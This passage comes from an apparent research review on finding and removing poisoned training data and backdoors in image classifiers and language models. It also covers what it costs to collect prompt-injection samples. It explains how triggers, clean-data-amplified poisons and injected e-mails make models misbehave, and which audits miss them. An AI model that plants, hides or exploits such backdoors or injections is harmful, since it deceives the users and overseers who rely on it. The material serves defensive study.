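| SAGE | 13.1% | 27.2% | 46.2% | 34.0% | 92.8–94.9% |
| Activation clustering | 4.3% | 89.2% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 90.2–94.7% |
| SPECTRE | 12.4% | 89.6% | 56.1% | 76.1% | 90.5–94.3% |
| Confusion training | 9.9% | 80.7% | 56.8% | 76.1% | 91.5–94.8% |
| FLARE | 4.5% | 7.0% | 10.2% | 7.2% | 45.9–55.1% |

Only SAGE greatly reduced the success rates of all four attacks and left a usable classifier. FLARE reduced all four rates further, but its classifier was wrong about half the time. Even SAGE's lowest rate, 13%, may be too high. If a customer could submit ten different photographs with the trigger, each with an independent 13% chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be about 75%.

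Confusion training did much worse here than in the tests by Qi and colleagues, where it caught every poisoned sample from an older SIG attack. The newer attacks may be harder to detect. Han and colleagues also don't state how many clean images they gave it, and its false-positive rate depends heavily on that number.

On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, SAGE found 126 of 250 poisons and removed 61 clean images. The attack's success rate fell from 30% (six of 20 attempts) to 10% (two of 20). Deep k-NN reduced the rate to 20%, and EPIC left it at 30% after removing 40% of the data.

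### Choosing the verified set

The clean examples need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking the same number from each class, SAGE needed about five confirmed poisons to find as many of the others as it had found with two. It also removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images, compared with about 180 to 220 for the balanced set. (The main results for the same attacks imply 350 to 510 for the balanced set, so the exact ratio is uncertain.)

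Random selection probably does worse because it misses some classes. If the defender draws 20 images at random from ten equally common classes, an average of 1.2 classes have no example. A clean image from a missing class has no close match among the verified clean images, so a confirmed poison may be the most similar example. The company would need verified conversations of every common kind, such as delivery questions, refunds and complaints. The work grows with the number of kinds or classes, and Tiny ImageNet would require 400 clean images at two per class.

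A labelling mistake in such a small set could also have a large effect. Suppose a hidden poison is equally similar to two confirmed poisons and to a third poison that an inspector has labelled clean. Its score can't exceed 2/3, because the mislabelled poison counts against removal. With two such mistakes, the score would fall below 0.5 and SAGE would keep the hidden poison. Han and colleagues did not test mislabelled examples.

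Each dataset in these experiments contained only one attack, and the confirmed poisons came from that attack. If two people had tampered with the purchased conversations and the company had confirmed poisons from only one of them, SAGE might miss the other attack. An attacker could also make the poisons less alike, though Han and colleagues expect this to make each poison less effective. They point out that an attacker may not have the extractor and can't know in advance which samples the defender will verify. They discuss adaptive attackers but leave the tests to future work.

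### Repairing a model when some poisons remain hidden

The company may discover the planted conversations after it has trained its assistant on them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, define corrective unlearning as removing the effect of manipulated data from a trained model when the developer has identified only some of those data. If $S_m$ is the set of manipulated samples and $S_f$ is the part that the developer has identified, the fraction identified is

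$$\alpha=\frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

A good repair restores correct answers on the affected inputs, such as images with the trigger, and preserves accuracy on everything else.

Earlier research on unlearning mostly concerned privacy. If a user asks a company to delete personal data, the company knows exactly which samples to remove, and retraining without them is the ideal result. With poisoning, the remaining data may contain poisons the developer missed, and the retrained model can learn the same backdoor from them. Goel and colleagues added a small white patch to 500 images in CIFAR-10 and labelled them all as one class. Deleting the known poisons and retraining did not help until the developer had identified at least 80% of all the poisons. Even at 80%, 100 poisons remain, or 0.2% of the training data. The researchers saw similar results when they poisoned only 0.2% of the data to begin with.

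One method they tested, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), worked with only 10% of the poisons identified. SSD changes the trained model's weights directly, without any retraining. For each weight $\theta_i$, it estimates how sensitive the model's error is to that weight on the known poisons, $F_i$, and on the training data as a whole, $D_i$. If $F_i$ is more than a chosen multiple of $D_i$, SSD shrinks the weight:

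$$\theta_i\leftarrow\min\!\left(\frac{\lambda D_i}{F_i},\,1\right)\theta_i$$

With $\lambda=1$, a weight that matters 20 times as much for the known poisons as for the rest of the data shrinks to a twentieth of its value. The hidden poisons barely reduce this shrinkage, because they are a tiny part of the data used to calculate $D_i$.

SSD lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images by an average of 8.9 percentage points. It also failed completely when Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. A trigger seems to depend on a few weights that SSD can find, while confusion between two classes is spread over many. Retraining did steadily better on the swapped labels as the developer identified more of them.

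Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), who also developed SSD, later reduced its damage to accuracy in *Potion*. They used a measure of importance that produces fewer extreme values, so the method is less likely to shrink a weight that the model needs. Potion can also choose how many weights to change when the developer doesn't know how much poison there is. It changes more weights at each step, checks how often the model still gives the known poisons the attacker's label, and stops when this rate has fallen to a fifth of its original value. Continuing until the rate reached zero would damage the model, because about a tenth of the poisons in CIFAR-10 already belonged to the attacker's chosen class, so the attacker's label is correct for them.

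The table gives Schoepf and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, averaged over different amounts of poison. The first three numeric columns show accuracy on images with the trigger, as a percentage of the accuracy of a model retrained without any poison. The last column gives the average change in ordinary accuracy when the developer has identified between 10% and 100% of the poisons.

| Repair | One poison identified | 10% to 100% identified, average | All identified | Change in ordinary accuracy, percentage points |
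|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 18.2% | 18.2% | 0 |
| Retraining without known poisons | 19.5% | 40.7% | 99.99% | 0.0 |
| SSD | 18.2% | 83.4% | 85.9% | −5.7 |
| Potion | 68.0% | 93.7% | 94.5% | −1.4 |

Retraining is the better choice for a developer who has found every poison, if it is practical. Otherwise, Potion did much better on average. Given a single known poison, it could remove much of a simple backdoor, but results varied a lot between settings, with a standard deviation of about 15 points.

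Other triggers were harder to remove. When Schoepf and colleagues put the patch in a random corner of each image, no method repaired the model at all from one known poison, presumably because one example shows the patch in only one place. With 10% or more of the poison identified, Potion restored 97.7% of accuracy on images with this trigger in a ten-class collection. It restored 80.8% for a wave pattern over the whole image and 70.8% for the fixed patch on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Schoepf and colleagues did not test swapped labels, because those samples share no feature that a method could remove.

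*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents RELOAD, a newer method designed mainly for deleting personal data. RELOAD takes one training step that increases the model's error on the samples it should forget, resets the weights most closely tied to them, and then trains the model on the remaining data. In a test with 100 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, it restored high accuracy on the affected inputs with only 10% of the poisons identified.

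This result is surprising because RELOAD's last step trains on the same hidden poisons that make ordinary retraining fail. Newatia and colleagues also report that Bad Teacher, an older method that trains the model to give random answers on the known poisons, did better than RELOAD on CIFAR-100 but required much more computation. Goel and colleagues, however, had found Bad Teacher ineffective. The ranking of these methods may depend on the settings, so a developer should test several on a model with a planted backdoor.

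### Tracing poison from one failure

A developer may notice an attack's effect before finding any of the poisoned samples. For example, the company might discover that its photograph classifier has labelled an obviously intact kettle "damaged". In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) try to trace such a failure back to the training samples that caused it.

They build on influence functions, which estimate how much each training sample contributed to a particular prediction. Let $z$ be the affected case together with the label that the model gave it, and let $z_i$ be a training sample. The influence of $z_i$ on the prediction is

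$$I(z_i,z)=\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i)$$

Each gradient $\nabla L$ measures how the model's error on that sample changes with each model weight, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. With this sign convention, a positive value means that counting $z_i$ more heavily in training would make the model more confident in the prediction.

Ranking training samples by influence alone gives many false alarms, because clean samples also contribute to the prediction. Δ-Influence therefore looks at how each sample's influence changes when the affected case changes:

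1. Calculate the influence of every training sample on the original case.
2. Give the case a random label and blur, rotate or otherwise alter the image.
3. Calculate the influences again and subtract the original values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with several different alterations.
5. Flag the training samples whose influence falls by more than a set amount under nearly all the alterations.

A poisoned sample supports the prediction because it links the trigger to the attacker's label, so its influence drops when that link breaks. A clean sample's influence usually changes little or in no consistent direction. Changing the label identifies most poisoned samples, and altering the image reduces false alarms.

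Li and colleagues tested three attacks, starting from one affected case each time. One uses a frequency trigger, a faint pattern over the whole image. BadNet uses a small patch, and Witches' Brew is the gradient-matching attack from the SAGE experiments.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: poisons found | CIFAR-10: precision | CIFAR-100: poisons found | CIFAR-100: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger | 100% | 13.3% | 100% | 2.9% |
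| BadNet | 99.1% | 17.6% | 96.9% | 37.3% |
| Witches' Brew | 19.4% | 3.3% | 62.4% | 2.1% |

When the model was retrained without the images that Δ-Influence flagged, the attack success rate was below 5% in all six cases, compared with only three for ordinary influence scores. But most of the images that Δ-Influence flagged were clean. Its precision implies that it flagged between about 900 and 4,300 of the 50,000 training images, while ordinary influence scores flagged between about 7,700 and 17,000.

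Starting from several affected cases instead of one can improve precision. With a BadNet attack on Imagenette, a ten-class collection of larger photographs, precision rose from 49.0% with one case to 66.7% with five, then hardly changed with ten. For the frequency trigger, it rose only from 25.8% with one case to 28.7% with ten.

On CIFAR-10, removing the images that Δ-Influence flagged stopped the Witches' Brew attack, although they included only a fifth of the poisons. Removing the other four-fifths had no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that only a few of the poisons matter and that Δ-Influence finds them. This could also explain why Deep k-NN weakened the attack after removing only 39 poisons. However, the flagged set also contained nearly 3,000 clean images, and the comparison set contained none, so the experiment does not separate the effect of removing the poisons from that of removing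 the clean images. Δ-Influence's AUC for this attack was 0.38, worse than guessing. Each result is an average of only three runs, which is very few for an attack on a single chosen image.

Starting from a known poison may work less well than starting from an affected case. When Li and colleagues started Δ-Influence from a Witches' Brew poison, it found 8.4% of the poisons on CIFAR-10, and the attack still succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100, it found 84% and stopped the attack. SAGE also starts from known poisons, and it found 480 of 500 on CIFAR-10 with this kind of attack. But it needs verified clean images too, and nobody has compared the two methods in the same experiment. A developer with a confirmed poison and an affected case could try both methods.

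The best repair depends on the mistakes in the list of suspected poisons. In the experiments of Goel and colleagues, the list contained only real poisons but was incomplete, so retraining failed and SSD worked. Δ-Influence usually lists most of the poisons that matter, but also many clean images. With such a list, Li and colleagues got the best results from retraining, or from further training on the remaining data, which takes less computation. SSD also removed the attacks but reduced the model's accuracy, because the clean images on the list led it to shrink weights the model needed for ordinary images.

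For the company's assistant, the affected case would be an unauthorised refund. The company would have to adapt Δ-Influence, since a conversation has no single label to change. It could perhaps replace the assistant's approval with a refusal and see which training conversations lose influence. This would require calculating a gradient for every conversation, which takes far more computation for a large language model than for the small image classifiers in these tests. A first step that needs less computation is to reword the customer's message one part at a time until the assistant stops approving the refund, then search the training data for the words whose replacement stopped the approval.

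## Poisoning that cannot be seen in single examples

Every method so far for cleaning training data labels individual samples, even Δ-Influence, which starts from a failure of the trained model. Recent experiments contradict the assumption behind these labels, that each sample is harmful or harmless on its own. A batch of conversations that plants no backdoor by itself can plant one as part of a larger training set, and adding clean conversations does not always weaken a poison.

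### A poison that clean data made stronger

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) named their finding after the homeopathic belief that diluting a remedy makes it stronger. Their simplest experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it on 30,000 correctly labelled digits, to about 97% accuracy, and then on 500 poisoned digits and 2,000 more correctly labelled ones. The poisoned digits were 0s to 4s with a small white square in the bottom right corner, all labelled "7". The 2,000 correctly labelled digits were 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s without that square. Half of them had a square in the bottom left corner instead, so the network could not simply learn that any white square means 7.

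The researchers tested the network on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s with the mark added, digits they had never poisoned. The network classified 9.8% of them as 7s. When they repeated the training with 9,000 clean 0s to 4s added, the figure rose to 60.5%. The network classified at most 0.3% of the same digits as 7s when they didn't have the mark.

The larger amount of data does not explain the rise, because adding 9,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead gave 6.2%. Nor does longer training, because every run had the same number of training steps. The network was therefore trained on each poisoned digit about 38 times without the clean digits and about 8 times with them.

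The network trained without the clean digits also classified 83.5% of unmarked 0s to 4s as "7", which anyone who checked its accuracy would have noticed. Adding the clean digits removed this error but left a backdoor, an error that appears only with the mark.

### Why clean examples change what a model learns

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. Applied to the digits, it says that the network can attribute the label "7" to two features of a poisoned image, namely its shape (a 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4) and the mark. Let $b_s$ and $b_m$ be the contributions of the shape and the mark, on a scale where 1 is the full planted behaviour. Training then minimises

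$$n_p(1-b_s-b_m)^2+q\,n_c\,b_s^2+a\,b_s^2+c\,b_m^2$$

The first term is the error on the $n_p$ poisoned digits, which have both features, so the two contributions should add up to 1. The second is the error on the $n_c$ clean digits, which have the shape without the mark and should give 0. The factor $q$ measures how closely the clean digits resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical apart from the mark). The last two terms penalise moving away from the original network. The model assumes that $a$ is much smaller than $c$, because the shape is a much stronger feature than a small mark and the network can use the shape with a smaller change to its weights.

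With only poisoned digits, any split between shape and mark fits the data equally well as long as the total is the same. The penalty decides the split, and it favours the shape. Each clean digit then makes it more costly to attribute the label to the shape, so more of the contribution moves to the mark. Solving for the mark's contribution gives

$$b_m=\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{c}{n_p}+\dfrac{c}{a+q\,n_c}}$$

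Clarke and colleagues illustrate their formula with $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$. With 500 poisoned digits, these constants give the following contributions.

| Clean digits added | Contribution of the shape | Contribution of the mark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 3% |
| 9,000 of the same kind ($q=1$) | 4% | 24% |
| 9,000 unrelated ($q=0$) | 88% | 3% |

A marked 8 has the mark but not the shape, so only the contribution in the last column applies to it, and that contribution rises eightfold. An unmarked 3 has only the shape, so its error nearly disappears. Both changes are in the same direction as in the experiment, and the last row fits the finding that extra 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s did not help the backdoor.

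The constants are only illustrative and do not fit the digits closely. For a marked 3, the two contributions total just 28% after the clean digits are added, yet the real network almost always classified such digits as 7. The formula also implies that no number of poisoned examples alone can raise the mark's contribution above about 3%, but in some of the language-model experiments, enough poisoned examples planted the behaviour without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues call the model a simplified hypothesis.

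### Judging samples one at a time

An inspector could have found the poisoned digits, because each had a visible mark and a wrong label. The experiments with language models are more worrying. In one, Clarke and colleagues tried to make Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, answer in German whenever a certain name appeared in the prompt. They used 5,000 poisoned examples, none of which contained a German word. Trained on these examples alone, the model never answered in German, even after as many training steps as the largest mixture of poisoned and clean examples received. With 100,000 clean examples added, it answered in German to 72% of prompts with the name and to none without it.

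Suppose the company tests the purchased conversations by training a trial assistant on them alone. The assistant might pass every test, and the company would then train the real one on the purchased conversations plus its own trusted ones. The trusted conversations are also customer-service exchanges, but they lack the trigger and the planted behaviour, so they could have the same effect as the clean digits. A trial is informative only if the company trains on the mixture it plans to use. A label from an outside auditor who examined the vendor's data separately has the same limitation.

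Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify a source, such as a template, before mixing data. The company could convert all its conversations to one format, so that the vendor's layout cannot serve as a trigger. The researchers have not tested this, and it would not remove a trigger in the text itself, such as a product code.

The evidence is too limited to show how often clean data strengthen a poison in practice. It comes from one team, which built its own poisons and used two fairly small language models. The effect was absent with one dataset of risky financial advice, where the poisoned examples alone were enough to make the model misbehave.

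Labelled examples of an attack may not solve the problem either. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that filtering with a classifier trained on labelled samples of the poison they were studying did not reliably stop it.

### Labelling whole models

A trained model reflects the combined effect of its training data, so a defender can label models instead of samples, marking those with planted backdoors as malicious and those without as benign. This also suits a company that downloads a trained model and never sees its training data.

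The US intelligence research agency IARPA built such sets in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2019. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's testers, including NIST, produced 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. They trained another 28,235 that were surplus or not accurate enough to release. In each round, research teams developed detectors on a public training set, and the testers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The table shows five of the 27 sets.

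| Set | Models | For training | For testing | Held back for a final test | Size of all files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 123 GB |
| March 2021 | Classifiers of positive and negative text | 1,656 | 504 | 504 | 35 GB |
| December 2022 | Detectors of malicious PDF files | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0.06 GB |
| April 2024 | Language models | 12 | 12 | – | 305 GB |
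| October 2024 | Language models that follow instructions | 11 | 136 | – | 318 GB |

Each sample is a whole model, so sets of language models are small. NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, the web page for the April 2024 set, lists only two training models and 12 test models. With so few samples, even a perfect result is weak evidence. If half the test models had backdoors and a detector caught all six, its true detection rate could still be as low as 61%, because a detector with that rate would catch all six about 5% of the time ($0.61^6 \approx 0.05$).

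The labels can also be wrong, even though the testers planted the backdoors themselves. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the first round, which used classifiers of invented traffic signs. Because of a software bug, four of the models labelled "poisoned" had no trigger, as NIST later told participants. Two were in the training set and two in the test set.

NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports an AUC of 0.97 for the best detector in that round, measured on the models held back for the final test. Over the whole programme, Reese and colleagues found two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's parameters without running the model. It takes little computation and worked best on small models for which the defender had labelled examples, but the signs of a backdoor were weaker in large models. Trigger inversion searches for an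 input change that makes the model misbehave. It was arguably the most successful approach, though it needs much more computation.

False positives were a major problem throughout, because a badly trained model also misclassifies some inputs consistently. Models can develop "natural trojans" without an attacker, for example by learning to associate cows with grass. Detectors also transferred poorly between kinds of model, and adapting one from images to text took considerable work. Reese and colleagues describe large language models as an unsolved problem because there are too many possible text triggers to search. They also consider the complete removal of a backdoor unsolved.

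The company can't train thousands of language models to make a labelled set. But if it fine-tunes an open model on the purchased conversations, it can compare the result with the original, called the base model, to see what the training changed.

### CANARY

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, compares the internal activations of the two models. The method has five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the base model at one middle layer, to split them into features.
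2. Run 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts on the model's subject through both models, and subtract the base model's activations at the last token from those of the fine-tuned model.
3. Pass the difference through the autoencoder and set to zero the features that mostly reflect style and formatting.
4. Calculate the squared length of the remaining difference for each prompt, and average it over the prompts.
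5. Compare the average with the scores of models fine-tuned on benign data. Raise an alarm if it is more than two standard deviations above their mean.

If $\Delta h(x)$ is the difference for prompt $x$, the score is

$$S(x)=\bigl\|\text{Dec}(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x))))\bigr\|^2$$

where Enc and Dec are the two halves of the autoencoder and mask removes the style features.

Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on medical advice, 1% to 20% of which was harmful. CANARY detected the poisoning with an AUC of 1.000 at every rate. A method that looks for harmful answers in the model's output found nothing until 7.5% of the data was harmful. Fine-tuning on a harmless legal persona or on random tokens gave an AUC of about 0.5, so CANARY does not react to just any change. After detection, suppressing 16 of the autoencoder's features reduced the share of harmful answers from 70% to 10%.

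Parekh claims in the summary an AUC of 1.000 at 1% contamination for four kinds of model, but the detailed results support this only for the 500-million-parameter model. At higher contamination rates, three of the four had an AUC of at least 0.95, and the fourth had about 0.82. The 500-million-parameter model's AUC also fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when Parekh used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Parekh presents the use of LoRA as an attacker's choice, but a company may also use it to save money.

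The gap between contaminated and clean models was 3.28 standard deviations at 1% contamination and 3.67 at 20%. This small increase needs an explanation, because Parekh's formula for the smallest detectable contamination assumes that the score rises in proportion to the amount of harmful data, which would normally produce a much larger gap at 20%.

CANARY needs no labelled prompts, but its alarm threshold depends on at least one model that the defender knows was fine-tuned on clean data. That knowledge is a label on a whole model, so the description of CANARY as needing no labels is only partly right. The method also needs a trustworthy base model and access to the activations of both models. The study's single author has promised to release the code on publication, and no one else has replicated the near-perfect results.

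### Localize-and-Detect

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses only models' outputs to look for poisons that make a model insert particular content whenever it does a certain kind of task. For example, a company's assistant might recommend a rival shop whenever a customer complains about a late delivery. No trigger word sets off the behaviour, so a search for one would find nothing.

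The auditor starts with a list of tasks and some prompts for each. Sun and colleagues used 141 tasks and 4,229 prompts. The first stage finds the tasks on which fine-tuning changed the model most:

1. Have the base model continue each prompt for up to 64 tokens.
2. Give the prompt and this continuation to both models, and record the probabilities that each assigns to the next token at every position.
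3. Measure how far the two sets of probabilities differ, and average the result for each task.
4. Keep the three tasks with the largest differences.

The measure in step 3 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $b$ are the probabilities from the fine-tuned and base models and $m$ is their average, it is

$$D=\frac12\sum_v p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{m(v)}+\frac12\sum_v b(v)\ln\frac{b(v)}{m(v)}$$

where the sums run over all possible next tokens $v$. It is 0 when the models agree completely and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when they have no likely token in common.

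Harmless fine-tuning also changes these probabilities, so in the second stage the auditor examines the answers themselves. Both models answer the prompts for the three tasks, 90 times per task. The auditor then searches for phrases of up to six words that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but never appear in the base model's. A phrase must also contain something that is not in the prompt. If such a phrase appears in at least 60% of the answers for a task, the auditor reports the model as poisoned, along with the task and the phrase.

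Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. Each was trained on 1,000 benign examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones. The audit identified the correct task for 56 of the 108 Llama models and 61 of the 108 Qwen models, and it flagged one of 30 clean models. Both stages are necessary, because when the researchers ran the second stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models.

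The results look better for strong attacks. In 53 of the Llama models, the planted content appeared in at least 60% of answers, and the audit named the correct task for 45 of these. This is partly because Sun and colleagues used the same 60% threshold to define a successful attack and to trigger the alarm. An assistant that recommended a rival in 40% of complaints would be a serious problem for the company, but it would count as a failed attack here and would probably pass the audit.

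The audit also depends on the task list. When Sun and colleagues removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 Llama models passed as clean. The audit also did worse when the benign training data was more varied. With 40 or 100 benign tasks instead of 20, it named the correct task for at most two of 12 models, down from eight. Keeping ten tasks after the first stage brought the number back to eight, but the second stage then took 3.3 times as much computation. The researchers also describe one attack designed against the second stage that still worked and escaped detection. They tested several models and attacks, but these results also lack outside replication.

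### What comparison with a base model can miss

Sun and colleagues also tried to locate the poisoned task from internal activations. Their results are the closest outside evidence on the idea behind CANARY. Differences in the final layer's activations put the correct task among the top three for 25 of the 108 Llama models, compared with 73 for the output probabilities. When the researchers also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison, internal signals put the correct task in the top three every time. In a small test, though, the best of these signals ranked a task first whether the model had trained on poisoned or clean examples of it. This suggests that activations can reveal what a model trained on without revealing whether the training was malicious. The study is not a replication of CANARY, since it used larger models, a different attack and no autoencoder.

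Both methods also need prompts that bring out the poison's effects. Clarke and colleagues measured how far training had shifted the activations of one model with the German backdoor. On prompts with the trigger, the average shift had a size of 708 and pointed mostly in the direction associated with German. On other prompts, its size was 207 and it was almost at right angles to that direction. An audit that used only prompts without the trigger would probably have missed this backdoor. Parekh's experiments had no trigger, so they do not show how CANARY would perform with one. If the purchased conversations contain unusual product codes, names or phrases, the company should include some of them in its audit prompts.

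### Why filtering still has a use

Many known poisons do leave detectable signs in individual samples. Human annotators caught most of the wrongly labelled images, and SAGE found nearly all the poisons in three clean-label attacks. Draganov and colleagues report that in their tests, ordinary data filters stopped standard poisoning attacks.

The digit experiment supports filtering, because the attack was much weaker with fewer poisoned examples. With 9,000 clean digits and 50 poisoned ones, the network classified 9.3% of the marked test digits as 7s, compared with 60.5% when there were 500 poisoned ones. A filter that removed nine-tenths of the poisoned digits would therefore have prevented most of the misclassifications. The limit on the mark's contribution also falls in the regression model. With the model's illustrative constants, that limit is 25% with 500 poisoned digits and about 3%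 with 50, however many clean digits there are.

Text filters may fall well short of nine-tenths, as the anomaly detectors tested on fine-tuning data did. A filter's success against visible poisons is also no evidence that it catches poisons that can't be seen in single examples, and the company can't know in advance which kind it has bought. It should filter the conversations, train on the full mixture, and then compare the result with the base model on its customers' usual requests. For a clean reference, it could fine-tune a second copy of the base model on only its own trusted conversations. The two fine-tuned models will also differ for harmless reasons, such as the vendor's writing style, so if the difference is large, the company should read the assistant's answers closely before concluding that there was an attack.

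## What it costs to build the sets for one use case

Suppose the company's assistant also reads e-mail, and the company wants a filter for prompt injections in those messages. It needs benign e-mails that someone has checked, attacks that someone has found or written, more of both for testing, and replacements when these go out of date. Over a given period, the cost is

$$C=n_b c_b+n_m c_m+T+rR$$

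Here $n_b$ is the number of benign samples and $c_b$ is the cost of checking one. $n_m$ is the number of malicious samples and $c_m$ is the cost of finding or making one. $T$ is the cost of an independent test set, $R$ is the cost of renewing the samples once, and $r$ is the number of renewals. Computing and the engineers who build the detector cost extra.

### What drives each term

The cost of checking a benign sample depends mainly on the expertise required. Most people can tell within a minute or two whether an e-mail tries to redirect an assistant, but even professional annotators miss most clean-label poisons in images. Checking images reliably may require a specialist, or the photographer's original file for comparison. Han and colleagues point out that the cost of checking grows in proportion to the number of samples.

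Privacy adds to the cost of using real messages because someone has to get permission and remove personal details. Piet and colleagues thought user traffic would give the most accurate test of a jailbreak detector, but privacy restrictions ruled it out. Sharma and colleagues collected their ordinary prompts from contractors instead of using customers' conversations.

The cost of a malicious sample depends on how rare attacks are, if the company looks for them in its own data. Let $c$ be the cost of one inspection, $\pi$ the share of samples that are attacks, and $d$ the share of attacks that the inspector recognises. Random inspection then costs, on average,

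$$c_m=\frac{c}{\pi d}$$

per attack found. If one e-mail in 10,000 is an attack and an inspection costs $1, each attack costs $10,000 even if the inspector never misses one. Writing an attack costs far less.

An automatic screen can make the search practical by reducing how much people have to read. Piet and colleagues found their 54 jailbreaks among nearly 20,000 supposedly benign chatbot queries by giving each query to a model and reading only the 1,200 that produced a toxic answer. They read about 22 queries for each jailbreak they found, compared with about 365 if they had read everything. This screen can't find a jailbreak that failed on the model they used.

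The test set needs attacks written by people who did not write the training attacks. If a detector catches 90% of attacks, a test on 100 attacks measures that rate to within about 6 percentage points, and a test on 400 to within about 3. Benign test samples take less work, because staff need to read only the messages that raise an alarm.

### Comparing the sources

The company can get samples in five ways.

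| Source | Price per sample | Realism | Reliability of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own traffic | Low for benign samples, very high for attacks | Highest | Fair, since unnoticed attacks may remain among the benign samples |
| Public datasets | Often free, apart from checking | Varies, since most were made for other systems | Varies widely |
| Synthetic generation | Very low | Lower, since samples share the generating model's style | The intent is known but the effect is not |
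| Red-teaming and bounties | A few dollars or less in prizes at large competitions, more for hired testers | High if testers attack the company's own system | High if a program confirms the effect |
| Incident forensics | Highest | Complete, but samples are few | Highest |

The closest public example to the company's filter is a competition that Microsoft and others ran from December 2024. Participants wrote e-mails meant to make an assistant send an unauthorised message (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, *LLMail-Inject*, 2025). The main phase had a prize pool of $10,000 (Microsoft, *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025).

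A later competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered assistants that use tools, write code or operate a computer. An attack counted as successful only if the assistant took the harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

| Competition | Prize pool | Participants | Attempts | Successful attacks | Prize money per success |
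|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, main phase | $10,000 | 621 | 370,724 | 25,323 | $0.39 |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | $40,000 | 464 | 271,588 | 8,648 | $4.63 |

The LLMail-Inject successes are distinct e-mails that made the assistant call its sending tool, whether or not a detector caught them. Only about 3,000 attempts in the main phase also got past the detectors and made the assistant send the right message to the right address, at a cost of $3.33 each.

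These prices are low partly because most participants earned nothing. Microsoft's *Announcing the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2024) divides the whole $10,000 among the top four teams. The prices also leave out the organisers' time and the cost of running the models. Hired testers, by contrast, are paid by the hour. Participants spent an estimated 3,242 to 7,417 hours (90% interval) attacking Anthropic's prototype classifiers, which would have cost between $162,000 and $371,000 at $50 an hour.

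Each working attack also costs more when a company's assistant is more resistant, because more attempts fail. In the Arena, about one in 12 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded (8.5%), compared with one in 200 on Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%).

Strong attacks are also harder to obtain from public sources. Abdelnabi and colleagues released their whole dataset under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of them against an open model, and none worked on a closed one. They gave the full data to government institutes in the UK and the US, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a study of an earlier competition, describes a set of 4,700 selected attacks that the competition's organisers keep private.

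A free dataset still needs checking. Piet and colleagues started with 2,674 entries that another collection had labelled as jailbreaks. They discarded 1,036 by keyword, read the other 1,638 and confirmed about 900, so they read nearly two entries for every usable attack. LLMail-Inject contains 208,095 different e-mails, but participants sent some of them only to see how the defences worked. The organisers' labelling model marked about 12,000 as containing no attack and about 38,000 as unclear. The 29,000 e-mails from both phases that triggered the tool are the safest choice for a malicious set, because a program recorded the effect. For the others, the company has to rely on the labelling model, which was right in 198 of the 200 cases people checked.

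Generated attacks may not work. Abdelnabi and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 500 new e-mails based on the techniques in successful ones, and 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. The others may still be useful for training a detector, which should also flag failed attempts, but a test should include attacks that would do harm. The researchers did not refine the failures, so the success rates apply only to first drafts.

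Forensics provides the strongest evidence for a label but yields very few samples. If a specialist who costs $90 an hour spends two eight-hour days tracing an unauthorised refund to three planted conversations, each confirmed poisoned sample costs $480.

### Paying for renewal

Both attacks and ordinary traffic change, so the company has to keep buying samples. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran a second phase of their competition in March and April 2025 with improved defences, including a list that blocked rewordings of earlier attacks. They later ran the same detectors on the tool-triggering e-mails from both phases. Microsoft's text classifier caught 60% of those from the main phase and 43% from the second, and an updated version fell from 68% to 49%. A general language model used as a judge fell only from 99% to 97%, and a probe on the activations of the open model Phi-4 improved from 88% to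 nearly 100%. The second-phase attackers faced stronger defences, so their e-mails may differ more from earlier ones than ordinary attacks would after the same few months. Even so, the results suggest that some detectors need renewal much more often than others.

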